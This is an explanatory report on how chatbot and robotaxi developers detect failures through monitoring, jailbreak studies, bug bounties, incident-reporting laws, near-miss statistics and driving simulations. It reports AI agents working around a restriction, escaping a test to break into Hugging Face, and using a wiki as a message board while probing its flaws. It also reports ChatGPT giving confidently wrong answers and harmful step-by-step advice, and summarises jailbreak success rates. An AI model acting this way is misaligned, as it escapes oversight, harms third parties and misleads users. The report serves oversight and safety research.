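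OpenAI published no margins of error and warned that the estimates could change materially. When events are this rare, the detector's mistakes can greatly distort the measured rate. If the detector catches a share *s* of true cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, a true rate *p* produces a measured rate of *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*). For a measured rate of 0.07%, the true rate could be 0.14% if the detector misses half the cases and raises no false alarms, or 0.05% if it catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of other users. OpenAI says it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't report *s* or *f*.

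OpenAI's figures also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, which is higher than any rate in the table. But their category includes other kinds of crisis, and they counted conversations, while OpenAI counted users and messages.

OpenAI's table of distress includes people whom ChatGPT answered well, so it does not show how often the chatbot failed. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80% in real traffic, but it did not publish the rate before or after. In test conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standard for mental health 92% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the tests are deliberately difficult and that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Multiplying the remaining 8% by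 the number of distressed users therefore would not show how many received a bad response. The standard itself is also uncertain, because clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

In a later update, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Such tests can show whether a model's answers get worse as a conversation goes on, but they don't measure how often distress occurs among users.

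### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI can watch its own staff's use of AI more closely. In March 2026, it described a monitor for internal coding agents, which are models that use tools to carry out programming tasks. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covers more than 99.9% of this traffic and, in standard setups, reads the agent's reasoning and actions as well as its messages. People see only the interactions that appear problematic. In one case, OpenAI found that its instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

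## What do jailbreak communities, outside researchers and incident reports reveal about chatbots?

Developers also learn of failures from people they do not employ. Some look for weaknesses, and others come across the damage afterwards. Their findings may reach the developer through a public post, a prize program or a private email. The law now requires developers to report some incidents to a government.

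### Communities that share jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys the jailbreaks that people shared during ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts (inputs to a chatbot) from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of these as jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 posted only once. But 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active account shared 36 over 250 days.

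Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of jailbreaks to see which were versions of one another, and found 131 groups. Nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups lasted 42 days on average. The larger ones lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. They suggest that people copy and adapt jailbreaks that work, while those that fail soon disappear.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms. A developer who watched only public pages would have found these prompts more than three months after they appeared on Discord.

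The researchers then tried 55 prompts from the larger groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's policies barred its models from answering. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered 41% of the time without a jailbreak, partly because it seldom refused questions on subjects such as financial advice and political lobbying. With a jailbreak, it answered 68.5% of the time on average, and nearly always with the most effective prompt. The best prompts also succeeded more than 90% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and on three models from other organisations, so a single public post can reveal a weakness in several companies' products.

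These numbers are a poor measure of how often jailbreaks occur in ordinary use. Jailbreaks made up 9% of the prompts in the census, but Shen and colleagues had chosen places where people share them. Members of these communities change an input until the model produces a forbidden answer, then post the version that worked. One success proves that the model can produce that answer, but to learn how many people obtain it, the developer has to search its own traffic for the posted prompt and its variants. Sampling traffic can miss new jailbreaks, because even a million conversations may not contain one that somebody will post tomorrow.

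Jailbreaks also turn up in ordinary chat logs. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to pick out the tactics in jailbreak attempts from two public collections of real conversations. They sorted the tactics into about 5,700 clusters, more than 40 times the number of groups in the earlier census by Shen and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because Jiang and colleagues counted tactics, several of which can appear in one prompt, while Shen and colleagues counted groups of similarly worded prompts.

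*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found almost no difference in complexity between jailbreak attempts and normal conversations, and only small differences between specialised jailbreak communities and general chat platforms. Over time, users' messages stayed about as complex while the model's replies became less toxic, which the paper attributes to better safeguards. However, toxicity is a weak measure of harm because a polite, accurate answer to a dangerous question would score low. Most of the datasets also lacked the dates needed to show a trend.

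### Prizes and outside tests

A developer can also run a bug bounty, in which it pays outsiders to search for flaws under conditions it sets. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty that tested a set of programs for screening a model's inputs and outputs. Participants could win up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

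That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on them, and four got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak.

Unlike a public forum, a bounty gives a rough measure of how much effort a failure takes to find, because the company sets the task and estimates the hours. The measure applies only to the version tested and the people who tried, so three thousand fruitless hours on the first version did not mean that the second would withstand a different group of testers. A bounty also directs attention to failures that the company already worries about. This prize did not cover other failures, such as a chatbot deleting spreadsheet rows without asking.

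Uninvited outside researchers can choose what to look for. Four cybersecurity experts found that 3,103 agents made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German site for software developers, between 11 May and 2 July 2026, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The agents identified themselves as OpenAI systems and used the site as a message board. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

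A company may show more of its records to investigators it invites, but it sets the terms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Both this case and the wiki became early tests of the new reporting laws, although neither involved an ordinary chat with a user.

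### Protecting people who report flaws

A researcher who gets a chatbot to misbehave may be breaking its terms of use, which risks a closed account or a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting a practice from software security, where many companies promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly.

Under the proposal, researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and describe each flaw on a standard form, so that the developer can reproduce it and judge its severity. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not only conventional security bugs, and give legal protection, known as a safe harbor, to research done in good faith. A shared hub would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw. This would help because some jailbreaks have worked on several companies' models. Without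 a hub, a researcher has to guess which other developers to tell, and each may have its own form and rules.

California has since adopted something like the hub, but for a much narrower set of events. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review the reports that developers send, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

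Legal protection for outsiders has advanced less. California law protects certain employees of AI developers who raise safety concerns, and a panel appointed by the governor recommended in November 2026 that the state extend this protection to contractors and former employees. Independent researchers would still not be covered. Matias and Zhang (2026) also report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that there is still no common standard for describing an AI incident.

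### Public incident databases

Volunteers and international bodies also collect incidents that have already become public. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded 435 in one month at the start of 2026. That is more than the database recorded in all of 2025, so the two must use very different methods or definitions.

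Neither count can show whether chatbots are becoming safer. The databases cover all kinds of AI, and a recent entry on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page concerns a police officer who used licence-plate readers to track a woman. Like NHTSA's crash counts, the totals also aren't adjusted for how much the systems are used, so a 55% increase in a year could reflect more use or more press coverage of AI. The entries are more useful individually, as descriptions of failures that a developer can try to reproduce on its own model.

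### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require, or will soon require, developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to a government.

| Rules | In effect | What developers must report | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office, without undue delay |
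| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | The state, within 72 hours |

The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. In California, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

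SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the definition covers theft of a model or loss of control over one that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

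Robotaxi companies have to report much smaller events. NHTSA's crash order requires a report when expected property damage reaches $1,000, compared with the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophe. Companies must report a fatal robotaxi crash to the regulator within five days, while the EU code allows ten days for a death involving a chatbot.

The rules also differ in how much a company must know before it has to report. For a robotaxi crash, even an unverified allegation starts the reporting period. Under SB 53, the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and for most kinds of incident the developer must first conclude that its model caused harm. Causation is much harder to establish for a conversation than for a collision. If a user is injured after a chatbot gives bad medical advice, it is also doubtful whether the developer has "lost control"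 of the model.

Developers may also have little reason to look for incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some of them an incentive to avoid reporting. They add that the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe incidents at all. They propose that companies further down the supply chain should report incidents too.

### How the first cases went

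The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, an Office of Emergency Services official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law requires reports only for a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and this one began in an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

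Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident did have to be reported in Europe, although similar ones in future may not have to be. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later filed an incident report about the German wiki. It filed no formal report about another incident, which involved the code repository RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. According to the same article, the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

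The public sees little of what regulators receive. NHTSA publishes data from robotaxi crash reports, but California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, with names removed and incidents combined, but only from 1 January 2027. A European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI's report on the wiki existed but would not say when the Commission received it.

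Public reports may omit many incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* stresses that no court has tested the allegations and that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

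Two days later, the governor's panel recommended that California widen its reporting rules and cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Legislators would have to pass both changes. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel considered only catastrophic risks, not harms such as threats to children's mental health. A law widened along these lines could therefore still leave out most of the failures that users meet in ordinary conversations.

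## Can near misses stand in for accidents that have not happened?

To judge how dangerous a failure is, a developer needs to know how often it leads to serious harm. At its present mileage, Waymo's fleet has a crash with serious injury or death about once every 25 weeks, so a year of driving would not show whether a software change had made such crashes more or less likely. Engineers therefore count frequent, mild events, called surrogate signals, as a measure of rare, serious ones. In driving, the usual surrogate is a near miss, which traffic researchers call a conflict.

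### Two measures of closeness

Time to collision is how long two road users have before they collide if neither changes speed or direction. When one car follows another, it equals the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 5. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. Researchers usually record the lowest value in each encounter, and many treat 1.5 seconds or less as a serious conflict.

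Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. If a cyclist clears a spot 12.0 seconds into a recording and a car reaches it at 13.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. The measure is suited to road users whose paths cross, and it requires no assumption about what the cyclist or driver would have done next.

Neither number measures danger directly. If a car follows 3 metres behind another at the same speed, its time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, yet it could crash if the car ahead brakes even briefly. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a critique of crash prediction, points out that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely and that researchers do not agree on which values signify danger.

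### The severity pyramid

Traffic researchers often picture events as a pyramid, with ordinary encounters at the base, conflicts and minor crashes above them, and a few fatal crashes at the top. If one conflict in 10,000 ends in an injury crash, 50,000 conflicts imply about five such crashes. This works only if the ratio is stable, even when the roads or the software change, because engineers want to measure the effect of those changes.

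Waymo's crashes suggest that the ratio for human drivers does not apply to robotaxis. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes for 271.3 million driverless miles. The human column shows the crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance.

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
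| Injury crashes for each serious one | 61 | 18 |

At the human ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. Waymo had three, but so few events are a weak basis for a ratio. Allowing for chance alone, Waymo's true ratio could be anywhere from about 21 to almost 300 injury crashes per serious one. The two columns also use different definitions. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while the human figures start from police reports and include an allowance for unreported injuries.

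An independent study found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo therefore had about 1.7 times as many crashes for each injury crash as human drivers did. The sample was again small, with 64 driverless crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police.

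One likely reason is that robotaxis have a different mix of crashes than human drivers. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Crashes between vehicles at intersections make up 8% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 39% of those expected from human drivers. If some types of crash tend to be more severe, a different mix changes the ratio.

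The ratio can also vary between places. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking by cars connected to Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. But the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, stretches with twice as much hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1% more in California.

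Hard braking is still useful for finding dangerous roads. One merge between two Bay Area freeways had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and hard braking was more than 70 times as frequent there as on the average California freeway. However, Li and colleagues compared recent braking data with crashes from several earlier years, so their result doesn't show that a rise in hard braking after a software update would predict a rise in crashes.

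### From near misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any yet observed. Hydrologists use it for floods. Traffic researchers can use it instead of the fixed ratio, estimating crash risk from how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains. If that pattern is smooth, they can extend it to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash.

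In the most common version, the researcher keeps only encounters whose lowest time to collision is below a threshold *u*, such as 1.5 seconds, and records how far below it each one falls. If the threshold is strict enough, the chance that an encounter falls at least *y* seconds below it is approximately

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* describes how widely the values spread, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. The researcher estimates both from the near misses. Setting *y* equal to *u* gives the chance that an encounter below the threshold is a crash, and multiplying this by the number of such encounters gives the expected number of crashes.

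The result depends heavily on the shape parameter. The next table shows the formula's results for an imagined intersection with five encounters a day below 1.5 seconds and a scale parameter of 0.4 seconds.

| Shape *ξ* | Chance that an encounter is a crash | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 110 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the fitted curve ends at a time to collision of about 0.17 seconds, so the model gives a crash zero probability. All three curves may fit the observed near misses fairly well, because they differ most where there are few or no observations. *Simulating the Unseen* raises this as its main objection to the method, since the assumptions about the curve's shape are strong and hard to verify.

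### Tests against real crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested the method on right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They observed traffic for eight hours and compared their estimates with past crashes. Seven of the 12 estimates fell within the confidence intervals based on the crash records.

The estimates were imprecise because the observation period was short. A simulation indicated that three to six weeks of observation would match the precision of four years of crash counts. However, five of the 12 estimates were outside the range.

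*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested the method on simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds, England. One simulator had learned from recordings of human driving, while the other followed fixed rules. The researchers ran each simulator five times per intersection, for an hour each time. When they analysed each run separately and averaged the results, the crash rates predicted from the learned simulator's near misses fell within the 95% confidence interval of the real rate at all five intersections. When they pooled the runs first, only three did. None of the predictions from the rule-based simulator, which they had not adjusted to local traffic, fell within the interval under either analysis.

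Five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds because the intervals were wide. An intersection with one crash a year had an interval from 0.21 to 2.92, so a prediction almost three times too high would still have counted as a success. The fitted shapes for the learned simulator ranged from −0.53 to −0.04, which covers all three rows of the table above.

The learned simulator also produced crashes, but these were useless as predictions. At one intersection, their rate worked out to 47,304 a year, compared with a real average of 2.67. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the simulator's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes.

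### Near misses in robotaxi data

In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) applied extreme value theory to recordings that Waymo's cars made in 2019 at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo had removed the places and dates to protect privacy, so the researchers could not look up whether crashes had happened there. Instead, they checked whether a model fitted to some of the near misses predicted the number of others.

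The model was least accurate for the closest encounters, which matter most for predicting crashes. Across the six sites, it predicted about 22 encounters with a time to collision of 0.5 seconds or less, when the data contained 15. At 0.2 seconds or less, it predicted about five when there were two. These counts are small, but if the overestimate keeps growing in proportion as the time to collision approaches zero, the predicted crash rate will be too high.

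*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) later extended the method to near misses with kerbs and medians, using recordings from self-driving vehicles at 28 sites on a Miami boulevard. Its model distinguished riskier from safer moments fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the paper defines "crash-occurrence risk" as the probability that the time to collision falls below a set threshold, so a high score does not show that the model can predict crashes.

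Both studies also describe traffic around the recording vehicles, including many vehicles driven by humans. A robotaxi company would need to fit the model to its own cars' encounters and compare the result with the crashes those cars had. Waymo has the data to do this for its 183 injury crashes, but its three serious crashes are too few for a meaningful test.

### Hazards without a close call

A car that enters a closed freeway lane, as Waymo's did in the autumn of 2026, may not come near anyone. If the lane is empty, time to collision and post-encroachment time cannot be calculated, because both require another road user, and the car has no reason to brake. The kerb measure would probably miss the error too, because it uses permanent boundaries from a stored map, and a car in the middle of a closed lane can be well clear of those.

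The danger of entering a closed lane depends on who or what is in it, so an operator could measure it by counting entries and estimating how often workers or parked vehicles are present. The lack of collisions so far is weak evidence that these entries are safe. Even if one entry in ten caused a collision, there would be almost a one-in-three chance of no collisions in 11 entries, the number in Waymo's recall documents.

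Even a perfect model of near misses would not include harm that happens without a collision. For example, a stationary robotaxi that delays an ambulance can hurt a patient it never comes near.

### When a user's mood worsens

A worsening of the user's mood could serve as a surrogate in chatbots, which have no physical distance to measure. Sheahan's study used AI judges that took this worsening as their starting point. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. The study used only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

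In one example, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently described a different earthquake. The user questioned the answer several times, but ChatGPT insisted that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the user's area. The judge noticed that the sources did not match the user's description and that ChatGPT had neither admitted uncertainty nor asked for the time and place.

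Another user wanted to make a girl cry and asked for increasingly harsh tactics. ChatGPT gave some advice about respect but also step-by-step instructions. The judge found the conversation because the user became anxious while waiting for the girl to reply. But the Model Spec rule that ChatGPT broke protects the girl, who was not in the conversation. If the plan had worked and pleased the user, the user's mood might not have dropped, and the judge might have missed the conversation.

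A doubled rate helps reviewers decide which conversations to read first, but most violations are still in the other conversations. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they contain only about a tenth of all violations. The real share is unknown because Sheahan doesn't report how often mood worsens or the underlying rate of violations.

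The true difference could also be less than double, because the judge may overlook an error unless the user points it out, as in the complaint about the Excel macro.

Sheahan also tested how well different models did as judges by comparing their ratings of problems, from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe), with those of human experts. GPT-5 did best, followed by OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models, mainly because the stronger judges found more of the real problems. Letting a judge reason for longer helped less than using a stronger model. Stronger judges therefore help developers find failures but make it harder to track them over time. A developer who switches to a better judge may see violations rise even if the chatbot has not changed, a problem that a fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds does not have.

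The largest gap is users who are pleased with a harmful answer. A search that starts from worsening moods would tend to miss them, as would a search of thumbs-down ratings.

### Repeated questions, abandoned chats and blocked answers

Other events in a chat might also serve as surrogates. A user who repeats a request may have received a wrong answer, as in the earthquake case, or may just want another version of a poem. An abandoned chat is even harder to interpret, because people leave both when they give up and when they have what they need.

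An answer that a safety filter blocks as harmful is closer to a near miss in traffic, because only the filter kept it from the user, much as late braking prevents a crash. But the number of blocked answers depends on how strict the filter is, and one person trying jailbreaks could produce hundreds. The count also omits harmful answers that reach users because the filter does not detect them.

### The missing link to serious harm

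Songchitruksa and Tarko could tell that five of their 12 estimates were off because police had recorded crashes independently of the near misses. Checking a chat signal requires a similar outside record of harm. Sheahan's study relates mood to violations of the Model Spec, which can be as minor as a redundant offer of help, and does not track whether users came to serious harm. Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs goes further by looking for signs that users had adopted such beliefs, but only in the conversations themselves.

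So neither study establishes a relation between a chat signal and serious harm like the one between traffic conflicts and crashes, which itself rests on modest tests. Data loss may be easier to start with than mental health, because users sometimes report the outcome in the chat. A developer could count how often its model writes code that deletes data without a backup, and how often the user then says that something important is gone. The second count would miss users who never return, so the ratio of the two would understate the harm.

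## How does a driving log become a test scenario?

Engineers can replay the recording of a near miss with different software to see whether the car would behave better, a method called counterfactual resimulation. To turn the replay into a lasting test, they vary the event, decide what counts as passing, and run the resulting cases on each new version of the software before release.

### Finding the event

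Most of a driving log is useless as a test scenario because nothing difficult happens in it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving for rare and challenging scenes in 11 categories, including construction zones, cut-ins and debris. Waymo used written rules together with AI models that interpret images and text to pick out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles.

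The reviewers' 70% rejection rate measures false alarms, but the exercise did not measure how many difficult scenes the search missed. If one in 10,000 of the remaining miles contained such a scene, the search would have missed nearly a quarter of all difficult scenes. The rules also rely on labels that other software attaches to the log, such as each object's type and position. If that software fails to recognise traffic cones, a rule that looks for cones will miss the scene.

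Waymo also has a program called the Critic, which evaluates driving and identifies areas for improvement. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the Critic, the driving software and the simulator all use the same underlying AI model. A weakness in that model could therefore cause a driving error and make the Critic miss it.

### From one event to a family of cases

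Disengagements are another source of events. In 2019, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign near Phoenix as a Waymo approached, and the test driver took over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020) simulated what the car would have done on its own. In the simulation, it braked from 44 to 31 miles per hour and the two vehicles collided.

For a replay like this, the simulator needs the Waymo's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and what its sensors recorded of the truck and other road users. The driving software controls a simulated car from that moment on.

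To turn the event into a family of cases, engineers vary its main quantities. Suppose the truck blocks the whole lane, so the car has to stop. Let *v* be the car's speed and *T* the warning time, meaning how long the car would take to reach the truck's path at that speed once it becomes clear that the truck will not stop. The car has a distance of *vT* available. If it reacts after *r* seconds and brakes at a constant rate *a*, it needs *vr* + *v*²/(2*a*). Dividing by *v* shows that it stops in time if

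*T* ≥ *r* + *v*/(2*a*)

The table applies this to imagined software that reacts in 0.5 seconds and an attentive human who takes 1 second. Both brake at 7 metres per second squared.

| Car's speed | *T* = 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Both crash | Only the human crashes | Both stop | Both stop | Both stop |
| 35 mph | Both crash | Both crash | Only the human crashes | Both stop | Both stop |
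| 45 mph | Both crash | Both crash | Only the human crashes | Both stop | Both stop |

On these assumptions, the simulated slowing from 44 to 31 miles per hour corresponds to a warning time of about 1.2 seconds, too short for either driver to stop. Even software that reacted much faster than a person would fail a pass-or-fail test based on the original event alone. The two drivers get different results in only three of the 15 cases, so engineers would learn most by adding cases with warning times between about 1.3 and 2.4 seconds.

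Waymo chooses its cases in a similar way. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) vary the reaction time of a simulated human driver and check whether the number of crashes changes. If the number hardly changes in a group of scenarios, they add more scenarios to that group.

A real family of scenarios could also vary the truck's speed, parked vehicles that block the view, and free lanes the car could swerve into. Ten values for each of six quantities would give a million cases, so Waymo tests representative combinations.

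The pass criterion depends on the failure. Waymo compares its software with the simulated human, because requiring no contact would penalise the software for crashes that nobody could avoid. For a closed freeway lane, the criterion could be that the car stays out of it. Xu and colleagues use human judgment for scenes where distances are hard to measure, such as a flock of birds on the road. Experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10, and software scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one.

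The finished family goes into the scenario catalog. Reusing the same scenarios lets engineers compare releases, but they may gradually tune the software to those cases. Schwall and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their results by replaying each takeover with the software version the car was running at the time, because later versions had been improved using lessons from those events.

### When other road users cannot react

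A recording shows how people responded to what the car did. If the new software behaves differently, the recorded road users don't respond to the change.

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the simulated Waymo, and the recorded car behind drives straight through it. In reality, the driver behind would probably have braked.

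Waymo therefore ran each replay with the recorded movements first and checked whether any road user overlapped with the simulated car. If one did, Waymo replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of human behaviour, which simulated when and how hard they would brake or swerve. This removes false crashes, but because Waymo used the model only after finding an overlap, it could miss real crashes in which someone swerves in response to the car's new behaviour.

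The result can also depend on small differences in how quickly the simulated people react. Suppose a driver is 15 metres behind a Waymo, with both vehicles travelling at 15 metres per second, when the Waymo brakes to a stop at 5 metres per second squared. If the driver brakes equally hard after 0.9 seconds, their car stops 1.5 metres short of the Waymo, but if they take 1.2 seconds, it hits the Waymo at about 12 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues used a single response for each situation, although they acknowledge that real drivers vary.

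Sometimes the researchers had to judge a person's condition. In one replay, a Waymo stopped for a driver heading towards it on the wrong side of the road. The researchers assumed that this driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the simulation ended in a collision at 29 miles per hour, though an alert driver might have braked or swerved.

Longer simulations need road users that react throughout. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) presents nuPlan, a public benchmark in which simulated drivers follow the lane and respond to other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists keep to their recorded paths because their behaviour is harder to model. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) describes a competition in which researchers build simulated road users meant to respond to anything an automated car might do.

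Such models are difficult to check because each recording contains only one outcome. It doesn't show how a driver would have responded if the Waymo had braked a second earlier. Realistic near misses are not enough to show that a model is accurate. The learned simulator tested on traffic in Leeds produced them, but it also produced thousands of times too many crashes at one intersection.

### Simulated contacts beside real ones

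Schwall and colleagues examined 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove around Phoenix with test drivers in 2019, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. They counted every contact, however slight, and every takeover that prevented one, according to simulation.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
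| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stopped Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on collision | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The actual contacts were mainly other drivers running into the back of Waymo's cars. The simulated collisions add many conflicts with crossing and turning vehicles, which test drivers had largely kept from becoming real collisions. They include five of the eight most serious events, those severe enough to set off an airbag. Two events in the simulated column also involved real contact, but the researchers counted the more severe simulated outcome.

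More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers. The 29 simulated contacts therefore came from a very large number of replays, and a slightly different model of human reactions could change the number of contacts.

### Replacing drivers in fatal crashes

Records of crashes by human drivers provide severe events that a robotaxi fleet may not encounter for years. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, unaware that Waymo would use the results, reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, onboard data recorders.

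The researchers then replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's software. If the original driver had been speeding, a Waymo that obeyed the limit might avoid the crash just by reaching the intersection later. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the vehicles would collide if neither took evasive action. They also assumed that the other party never reacted, which usually makes a crash harder to avoid. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

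After exclusions such as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, 72 crashes remained. In 52 simulations, a Waymo replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided a collision every time. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those collisions and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, were unchanged.

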